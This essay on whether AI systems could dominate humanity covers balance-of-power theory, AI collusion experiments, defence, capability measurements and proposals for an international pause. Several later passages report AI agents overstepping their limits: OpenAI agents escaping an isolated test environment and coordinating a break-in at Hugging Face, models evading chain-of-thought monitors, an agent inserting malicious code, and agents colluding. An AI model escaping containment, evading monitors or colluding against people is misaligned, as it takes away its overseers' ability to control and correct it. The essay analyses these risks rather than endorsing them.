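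## Would rival machines keep one another in check?

People could not remove a ruling machine that had no rivals. But if several powerful machines had different aims, each would have to guard against the others, and people might survive between them, as Siam did between Britain and France.

### How a balance of power works

Balance-of-power theory holds that states ally against any state that threatens to dominate the others, because each fears it will be next. Between 1792 and 1815, European states formed seven coalitions against France. Britain and Russia had very different governments and did not much like each other, but both feared Napoleon. The theory appeals to people who worry about AI because it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill.

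Balancing can also fail. In ancient China, six states repeatedly allied against Qin, the strongest state. Qin broke up the alliances by bribing individual members and bargaining with them, and conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC.

A weak party can have surprising influence when the stronger parties are balanced. Suppose three parties have 4, 4 and 1 votes, and 5 votes are needed to win. Any two of them can win together, so the party with one vote has as much power as either of the others. But if the two strong parties always vote together, the weak party has no power. It also has none if one strong party takes a single vote from the other, because the largest party then has 5 votes and can win alone.

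From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg could never decide the result of a qualified majority vote in the council of the European Economic Community. It had 1 of the 17 votes, and a majority was 12, so its vote would have mattered only if the other members' votes in favour added up to 11. They never could, because each of the other five members had 2 or 4 votes.

Among armed powers, a weak party's bargaining power depends on what it can add to a fight, and the strong may prefer to divide its property among themselves. Poland lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria. By 1771 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, which alarmed Austria. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which Russia limited its gains from the Ottomans and all three powers took land from Poland instead. Poland lost nearly a third of its territory in 1772.

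In 1790 Poland made an alliance with Prussia, which looked like a sensible way to use one neighbour against another. When Russia invaded two years later, Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 both took more Polish land. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left in 1795, which preserved the balance among the great powers but ended Poland's existence as a state until 1918.

### How AI systems might restrain each other

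The physicist and science fiction writer David Brin wants AI systems to police one another. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he proposes that every system above a certain level of ability should have a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware. People and other systems could check this identity and refuse to do business with any system that lacked one. A system that exposed a rival's misconduct would earn more memory or processing power. Brin thinks this could keep working after machines became too fast for people to supervise, because the systems monitoring them would be just as fast.

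Brin's model is the way lawyers, companies and scientists catch each other's mistakes. In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (2026), he still considers such rivalry the only thing that has ever tamed human predators. But rival lawyers argue in front of a judge, and the state enforces the verdict. If people couldn't follow what the machines were doing, they would struggle to tell a true accusation from a false one. The machines also might not need the rewards people could offer.

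Robin Hanson would rely on shared law because he expects many AI systems to have their own reasons to uphold it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, would rather not create rival rulers. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he suggests dividing large tasks among many systems so that nobody has to trust any single one. Some would propose plans, others would look for flaws, and people would choose between the plans. Specialised systems would then carry out small steps while others checked the budget and the results.

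Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to improve everyone's defences. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which an AI system kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario becomes immensely powerful while everybody else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second strongest could put air filters and sensors in people's buildings. People would also have loyal AI on their own devices to warn them when another system was manipulating them.

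All this requires the technology to spread. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties.

### Could one system pull ahead?

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a single decision-making power that no rival can check. An AI system might become one by improving itself faster than its competitors. In one of his examples, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If its closest rival moves at the same pace but reaches human-level AI six months later, the project will reach strong superintelligence three months before the rival's system does most of the work of improving itself.

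Whether a lead is long enough depends on what the leader can do with it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model a leading AI that can permanently disable a rival unless the rival prepares a defence in time. If an attack takes *A* days to prepare, a defence takes *D* days, and the rival is *L* days behind, the leader wins if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

The rival therefore has to make up for its late start and prepare its defence. If an attack takes 6 days, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 60 days, the leader strikes long before the rival is ready on day 63. If an attack takes 30 days and the lag is only 15, the rival is ready on day 18, before the leader can strike. Allowing for some uncertainty in these numbers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the leader's chance of winning at almost 100% in the first case and about 0.3% in the second.

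A leader that could win might still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 10, peace at 6 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it had a 92% chance against each rival, and these chances were independent, it would have a 61% chance of beating six rivals but only a 56% chance of beating seven, so a seventh rival would deter it. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a method that disabled one system might work on every system that ran similar software. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that having more rivals generally makes attacking less attractive, as does uncertainty about who is ahead. If the leader valued a failed attack as much as peace, however, even a tiny chance of winning would be enough to make it attack.

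Hanson doubts that one project would get very far ahead. In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, he argues that technologies rarely advance in big jumps, rarely improve abilities across the board, and rarely stay secret within one project for long, so a technology that did all three would be rarer still. But AI already improves a wide range of abilities, so much of his case now depends on his claims about jumps and secrecy.

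AI companies' leads over their competitors have been fairly short. Other companies took about a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Ideas spread because researchers change jobs, companies publish some of their methods, and competitors can study a product once it is released. But release dates don't show what companies have kept to themselves, and a few months could matter much more if progress sped up. If AI did twenty years of weapons research in one year, a six-month lead would equal ten years of research at the earlier pace.

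Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, thinks a six-month lag would probably leave a defender too far behind. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI system safe to set a company back by more than that, so the systems on humanity's side might be the ones that are behind. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied that a six-month lag seems manageable because the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years to build. That is reasonable if an attacker needs factories and robots, but less so if it can win by breaking into computers.

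The belief that a lead would be decisive also makes a balance harder to keep. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that whoever led on superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, so the United States had to win. Buterin thinks this attitude increases the danger, because a single dominant AI would leave people with no countermeasures if it were misaligned.

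### Would the machines collude?

Rival AI systems can protect people by checking one another only if they don't all take the same side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that one AI system in ten is aligned with humanity. A single ruling system would then have a 10% chance of being aligned, while in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be on people's side. They think people would be safer with the large population, provided the systems didn't fight constantly and harm people in the process.

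This argument assumes that one system's alignment is largely independent of another's. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Abram Demski argues that even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data, so either most of the systems would be aligned or hardly any would be. Even if a tenth were aligned, the other nine-tenths might unite against them.

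Lukas Finnveden, also commenting there, expects misaligned superintelligences to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils, much as Poland's neighbours divided Poland. Another commenter replied that one of them might do better by siding with people. If three systems split everything equally, each gets a third. If one instead helped people defeat the other two in return for 80%, it would gain on average as long as its chance of winning was above about 42%. So people might have bargaining power, but only if their help made victory that likely.

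People would also need their ally to keep its promise. Once it had defeated its rivals, people would lose the bargaining power that came from being able to side with another machine, much as Tlaxcala lost its bargaining power when the Aztecs fell. In the voting example, the weak party has power only while both strong parties exist and oppose each other. People would therefore gain more from a lasting standoff than from helping any machine win.

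Drexler thinks people can arrange AI systems so that collusion fails. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. It is harder when there are many different systems, their contact is limited, and one honest critic can expose the rest. If each of ten independent reviewers had an 80% chance of joining a cover-up, all ten would join only about 11% of the time. If the ten were copies that always made the same decision, all ten would join 80% of the time.

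Critics answer that machines much cleverer than people would find ways to cooperate that no designer had foreseen. Drexler considers this objection too vague to justify giving up on the idea that rival machines could keep one another in check. His claim is easier to test on present systems, though they are much weaker than the ones he has in mind.

*Colosseum* (2026) tests groups of language-model agents meant to cooperate on a shared task. It measures collusion by how far the agents' actions reduce the group's result below the best possible. When the researchers opened a secret channel between some of the agents, most of the models tended to collude without being asked. But the agents often made plans to collude in their messages and then didn't carry them out, so judging by the messages alone would have overstated the problem.

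Agents can also collude without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents saw only past prices and sales, and nobody told them to collude, yet they kept prices above the competitive level. Changing a few innocent-looking phrases in their instructions changed how high the prices went. Cutting off communication between systems may therefore not prevent collusion if they can watch what their rivals do.

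Models also differ in how well they cooperate. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had copies of the same model play a game in groups, where the recipient of a gift got twice what the giver gave up. The most successful half of each generation survived and influenced the next. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up much richer than groups of GPT-4o because they gave more. This suggests that collusion isn't automatic, but these models are old, and more capable ones may also cooperate better.

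None of these experiments involved systems deciding whether to take power from humans, so they are better evidence that AI systems can collude than that rival superintelligences would.

### Can defence keep up?

If attacks usually succeed, a balance won't last, because whoever strikes first wins. Computer security seems to favour attackers at first, since an attacker needs only one flaw the defender missed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that this can change as both sides invest more.

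Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find some at random. If each finds one, the attacker has a 90% chance of finding a flaw that the defender hasn't fixed. If each finds five, the attacker's chance rises to 99.6%. But if both find all ten, the attacker has no unfixed flaw to use. So automating the search for flaws could make people less safe for a while, even if it made them much safer in the end.

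Buterin expects defenders to win in the end, because developers could use AI to find all the serious flaws before releasing a program. He admits that he is more optimistic than most experts, and that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws. Hospitals and power stations also run old equipment that their owners rarely update, so known flaws can remain unfixed.

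Buterin is also hopeful about defending against biological weapons. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, rapid testing by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for an eighteenfold reduction overall. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an eighteenfold reduction would bring this down to one or fewer and the outbreak would not grow. A tenfold reduction, the bottom of Buterin's range, would not be enough for measles, and an engineered disease could be worse.

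Defences don't have to be perfect to deter an attack, though. As Buterin points out, an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk it on an attack that could partly fail. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, how much an AI would lose by failing has the same effect.

Kokotajlo mainly objects that the defences might never exist. A misaligned AI relied on to design them could do poor work on the ones that threatened its plans, and its owners might not notice. He also doubts that people can always rely on defence, since societies deal with murder by catching murderers rather than giving everyone body armour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, adds in the same discussion that defences tend to arrive late, and asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

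### How long could a balance protect people?

People would have a real share of power only if at least two AI systems, or groups of systems, were of similar strength and had aims that were hard to reconcile. People would also need to control something that could decide a contest between them, such as chip factories, power stations or the legal right to operate, and be able to switch sides. Attacks would also have to be risky enough that no side tried to win by force.

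If only some of these conditions held, people might survive without being independent. Two machines that each refused to let the other have Earth might leave humanity alone for a long time, but people would have no say in how long. A war between the machines could still harm people.

The conditions could end at different times. One AI system might pull ahead of its rivals within months. Human control of chips and electricity might last for years, but that control would matter less as AI systems learned to supply themselves. If a balance had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 36% chance of lasting twenty years and an 8% chance of lasting fifty.

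People could use that time to strengthen their defences, for instance by replacing old software in power stations while several systems competed to sell them something better. While human help still mattered to the machines, people would also have to stop their suppliers from merging.

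## Do present AI systems have what domination would take?

How long people have to strengthen their position depends partly on how close AI systems are to being able to dominate them. AI systems would need to be able to overpower people, resist correction and coordinate with many other systems, and they would need supplies that people couldn't cut off. They would probably also need a motive, because although power alone is enough for domination, a system that never sought power would get it only if people handed it over. Evidence that AI systems meet one of these requirements does little to show that they meet the others, and Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own argument.

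### What AI systems can do

METR, a non-profit, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A system's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A system with a one-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in an hour.

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the horizon had reached about a working week for systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach about ten working weeks a year later. METR's older tasks gave unreliable results above about 16 hours, so METR added much longer ones, but it had to estimate how long people would take to do them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's account of the new measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities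 are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

A steady doubling of the time horizon doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth look less impressive, but not the recent growth, because recent horizons are well above 30 minutes.

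A bigger doubt is that a computer can check the answers to most of these tasks. Companies train AI systems by rewarding success, which is much easier when a program can detect it. METR therefore added some tasks that require judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

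Mathematics is the extreme case of work that a computer can check. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's chatbot Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Common Dreams called the claim unverified. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts it in *AI #196* and reports that Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A correct proof would be an extraordinary achievement, but nobody can check a plan for taking over a country this way before trying it.

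AI systems also do less well at real work than in tests. OpenAI reports that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Russian technology site iXBT gives these figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. They therefore succeeded about half the time on tasks of a few hours, while in METR's tests AI systems did so on tasks that would take a person a working week. The comparison is loose, because researchers chose what to give the agents and may have given them harder work as they improved.

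Ramez Naam, whom Pinker quoted on the difficulty of making chips, sets a higher standard in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from tests are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concludes that the well-known charts of AI progress badly mislead people about present abilities and future growth.

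Naam makes a strong case about AI as an employee, but an attacker can tolerate more failure than an employer can. An attack with ten steps, each with an even chance of success, succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If a thousand copies tried it independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 62%. This assumes the failures don't alert anybody, which is more plausible for breaking into computers than for overthrowing a government.

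Breaking into computers is also the most dangerous thing present systems can do. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety document, which rates GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, as Critical for cybersecurity, the top level on OpenAI's scale, and High, one level lower, for biological and chemical dangers. A system with such skills could shut down a hospital or steal a lot of money. To rule a country, it would also need people to obey it, or machines that could force them to.

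### What they still need from people

At present AI needs a great deal from people, which gives them leverage over it. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts from hundreds of suppliers. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. In February 2021 a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's chip factory in Austin, Texas, and production took about six weeks to return to normal, even though the factory had all its engineers and could get help from the rest of the world.

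Robots are a long way from replacing these workers. They do best at repetitive jobs in places designed for them, such as welding in a car factory. Amazon installed its millionth warehouse robot in 2025 and still employed about 1.5 million people. Finding and mending a burst cooling pipe in an unfamiliar data centre is much harder for a robot than moving shelves. AI may speed up the design of better robots, but somebody would still have to build them, along with the factories and mines that supply them.

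This dependence protects people less than it might seem. An AI system that had taken over a data centre could run on the existing chips for years, although it would need constant electricity and cooling. It also wouldn't have to replace human workers if it could get them to work for it. A system with stolen money could rent computers and hire people who didn't know who was paying them.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks such a system could recruit human allies or turn people with conflicting aims against one another. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that a person on the street might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or a government was abusing AI. Cortés similarly got most of his army from people who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Human supplies give people leverage over AI only if the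 people who provide them know what they are supplying and are willing to stop.

AI systems depend on people less for research than for electricity and repairs. OpenAI's specialists said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, although one credited an agent with important suggestions. But when OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's members or 30% of its computing power. AI systems could therefore take over much of the research long before the physical work.

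### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence on resistance, coordination and motive comes from an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computers when the agents escaped from an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They interfered with OpenAI's infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared channel, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work and told one another what they had found.

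The agents got round restrictions that people had put on them. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. Wiener feared that people might have a working switch and not know when to press it, and OpenAI was in that position for about a week. It then contained the agents and changed how it tests them. This was a serious failure but not a loss of control, because OpenAI regained authority over the agents.

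Newer models may be harder to catch. OpenAI's safety document reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests the newer model was also better at evading monitoring of its "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Mowshowitz says that monitors who see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he doubts this will last.

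Other companies besides OpenAI have this problem. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source software package, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. In the lecture that the Romanian broadcaster was reporting, Christiano said nobody has yet shown that current methods of controlling advanced systems work, including using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

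At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents organised a joint attack without anyone asking them to. This is striking because earlier experiments on collusion mostly involved a handful of agents. But the attackers all came from one company and had been working on the same kind of test, so the attack is poor evidence about whether OpenAI's systems would cooperate with Google's. About 500 agents from the same company did not take part, so even agents from one company don't always act together.

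It is harder to say why the agents did it. Christiano argues that present training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

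Those gaps are very large. Christiano answers that punishment can teach agents to hide their cheating, and that an agent that pursues a score hard enough may come to treat the people who enforce the rules as obstacles. This resembles Russell's coffee robot, which has a reason to disable its off switch. But a system that cared only about its score on today's test would gain little from controlling humanity next year. In Saklakov's model, too, a machine that cares little about the future has no reason to attack. The danger is greater if training gives systems goals that outlast the task, and the Hugging Face incident doesn't settle whether training does this.

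### Is AI speeding up its own development?

All of this could change quickly if AI systems were doing much of the work of improving AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out whether they were. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main result: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

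METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace of research doubled, it would have reached 1.2 times its earlier level without AI. On these figures, AI by itself made research about 1.7 times as fast, slightly less than double. Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity, up to 12 times, but METR treated these as very weak evidence because they came from quick polls, and because a programmer who works 12 times as fast may still have to wait days for an experiment to finish.

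Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to verify. His motive is reasonable, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR depends on Anthropic for access.

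The speed-up has other possible explanations. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Both claims could be right if Anthropic spent more on staff and experiments.

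OpenAI's figures don't show a doubling. Its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the leading models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's recent pace is about 17% faster than that, so another company may have doubled its pace without the whole industry doing so.

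Even a lasting doubling wouldn't prove that an intelligence explosion had begun, because further improvements may be harder to find. Suppose AI's abilities double in 12 months, and each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each doubling also takes 1.3 times as much work as the last, the next two will take about 10.4 and 9 months, so progress will accelerate. If each takes 1.8 times as much work, they will take about 14.4 and 17.3 months, so progress will slow down even though AI is helping more each time. METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding.

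The companies' own risk ratings offer some reassurance about the models they have assessed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's May review (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the same risks did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was too small and vague.

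Public ratings can also leave out doubts. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of that statement added that a doubling was plausible. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, and it is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to customers.

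### What experts expect

Some well-informed people are now very worried that AI could soon take over. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano said the risk of this happening within a year is closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, led AI safety at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave these forecasts as a private citizen.

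Other warnings concern different outcomes. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports forecasts by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, and Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT. Set beside Christiano's, they are harder to compare than the percentages suggest:

| Who | What would happen | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takes over | Within a year | About 10% |
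| Christiano | AI takes over, if companies build it as fast and as easily as they can | No date | About 50% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Tegmark | People lose control, after an unrestrained race to build billions of superintelligent robots | Within a few decades | Well above 50% |

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems decide what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. Many people might die, but humanity could lose its independence this way and still survive, so his 10% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. He also says he has no quantitative model behind his judgement.

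Hinton considers Hubinger's 10% a reasonable estimate, and has warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that superintelligence is arriving and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams quotes him saying that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Wang runs one of the laboratories trying to build superintelligence, which may give him good information but also a reason to make the technology sound powerful.

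Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea that AI could overthrow a government by May 2027 an outlier even among AI safety researchers, most of whom think such dangers are a few years away. It also notes that these researchers are a small circle. Two of the most alarmed, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano, are married, so their warnings may not be fully independent.

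The sceptics also disagree with one another. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, thinks AI could make cyberattacks and biological weapons worse, but sees no credible way for it to cause human extinction soon. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in September that present systems were nowhere near the general abilities of humans. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks AI will take years, if not decades, to match them. He cites multitasking as one skill in which people still lead, but this is a weak example because a company can run thousands of copies of a system at once.

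The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein goes further and denies any risk of superintelligence. She thinks the danger comes from the people who control the technology. A small group could use obedient AI to dominate everyone else, whether or not superintelligence is possible, but this doesn't show that AI will stay obedient.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI's success at programming and mathematics will soon extend to other work. Christiano expects AI to automate AI research as it has begun to automate mathematics, while Naam expects much slower progress, based on records of real work inside companies. If superintelligence within a year were a tenth as likely as Christiano thinks, the rest of his reasoning would put the risk of a takeover at about 1%.

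### How close are they?

Present AI systems probably couldn't dominate humanity if they tried. They have some of the necessary ability, since they can break into well-defended computers, but they are unreliable at long real-world projects and have poor judgement. Ability is the requirement that is changing fastest, and a year-old assessment of it would already be badly out of date.

Present AI systems are further from being able to do without human supplies than from meeting the other requirements for domination. Even a superintelligence would need time to build factories and robots, though it might rely on people it had paid or deceived in the meantime. Present systems have evaded human control for days, but they have not sustained this against people who knew what was happening. There is stronger evidence that they can coordinate, at least among agents from one company. Nobody has seen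 rival companies' systems combine against people.

The evidence is weakest for a motive to dominate. No incident so far shows an AI system trying to rule anyone, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being told to. If more capable systems did something similar in pursuit of lasting goals, people might not discover those goals until the systems were much harder to stop.

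## Could humanity avoid creating a stronger power, or keep pace with it?

People have a say in whether machines more powerful than themselves will exist, because somebody has to build them, whereas the Aztecs had no say in whether Spain built ships. Humanity could keep its independence by not building such machines, or by waiting until it knew how to build them safely. If it built them anyway, people might try to keep pace by making themselves more capable.

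### Proposals to hold back

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but does nothing else. Aguirre, a physicist who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, would let companies build systems like these under suitable rules, but not a system that had all three properties at or above the level of top human experts.

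His main tool is a limit on computing, which is easier to measure than intelligence. He would initially allow at most 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to build any system, more than anyone had used when he wrote, and at most 10²⁰ operations a second to run it. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so about 100,000 of them would reach the speed limit. Together they would perform 10²⁷ operations in about four months.

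Aguirre would also make companies strictly liable for systems that combine all three properties. They would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if they had taken every reasonable precaution, as firms that transport explosives do. A company could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it. Liability rules could take effect sooner than a new regulator, but they would do little to prevent a takeover, since no court could collect damages afterwards. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for the largest risks, and wants a licensing system as well.

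In October 2025 his institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon among the signatories. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The statement doesn't specify who would decide when the conditions had been met.

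Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, president of the institute that released the poll with the call, claimed that 95% didn't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the present lack of regulation, which is a much weaker finding than opposition to a race.

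The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which might last for decades.

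### The fear of being second

Neither the United States nor China wants to be the only one to pause AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Suppose two governments, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race, and that the outcomes are worth:

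| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10 each | A 0, B 8 |
| **A races** | A 8, B 0 | 4 each |

A and B each do best if neither races, because even the winner of a race might lose control of what it built. But if A expects B to race, A does better by racing too. If B holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* to A and racing is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*). A should therefore hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will.

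Inspections make holding back less of a gamble. Suppose they have a probability *d* of exposing a secret project early enough for the other side to catch up, which leaves both racing and getting 4 each. A then needs to be only

2/3 × (1 − *d*)

sure of B. If inspectors would catch 80% of secret projects in time, this is about 13%. A loses less if B cheats, and has less to gain by cheating itself.

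Some officials may think winning the race would be better than joint restraint. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this general outlook the "dominance doctrine". Like Aschenbrenner, its supporters think a lead in superintelligence would be decisive, and they expect the winner to keep control of the superintelligence. If winning is worth 12 instead of 8, each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust alone can't help, but inspections still can. Once inspections would catch more than a quarter of secret projects, holding back becomes the better choice for a government that is sure enough that its rival will hold back too. If they would catch 80%, the government needs to be only about 15% sure.

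These numbers are invented, and the 80% is the hardest to achieve. Inspectors would have to find a secret project before its lead became decisive, and they might have years or only weeks to do it.

### What inspectors could check

Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and only a few companies make the chips. Aguirre would use security features like those that let Apple lock a stolen phone remotely. A chip could prove roughly where it was by answering a coded message. If the answer came back within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the sender, because no signal travels faster than light. Chips could also stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licence. Aguirre thinks a handful of companies could run such a system without seeing anyone's data.

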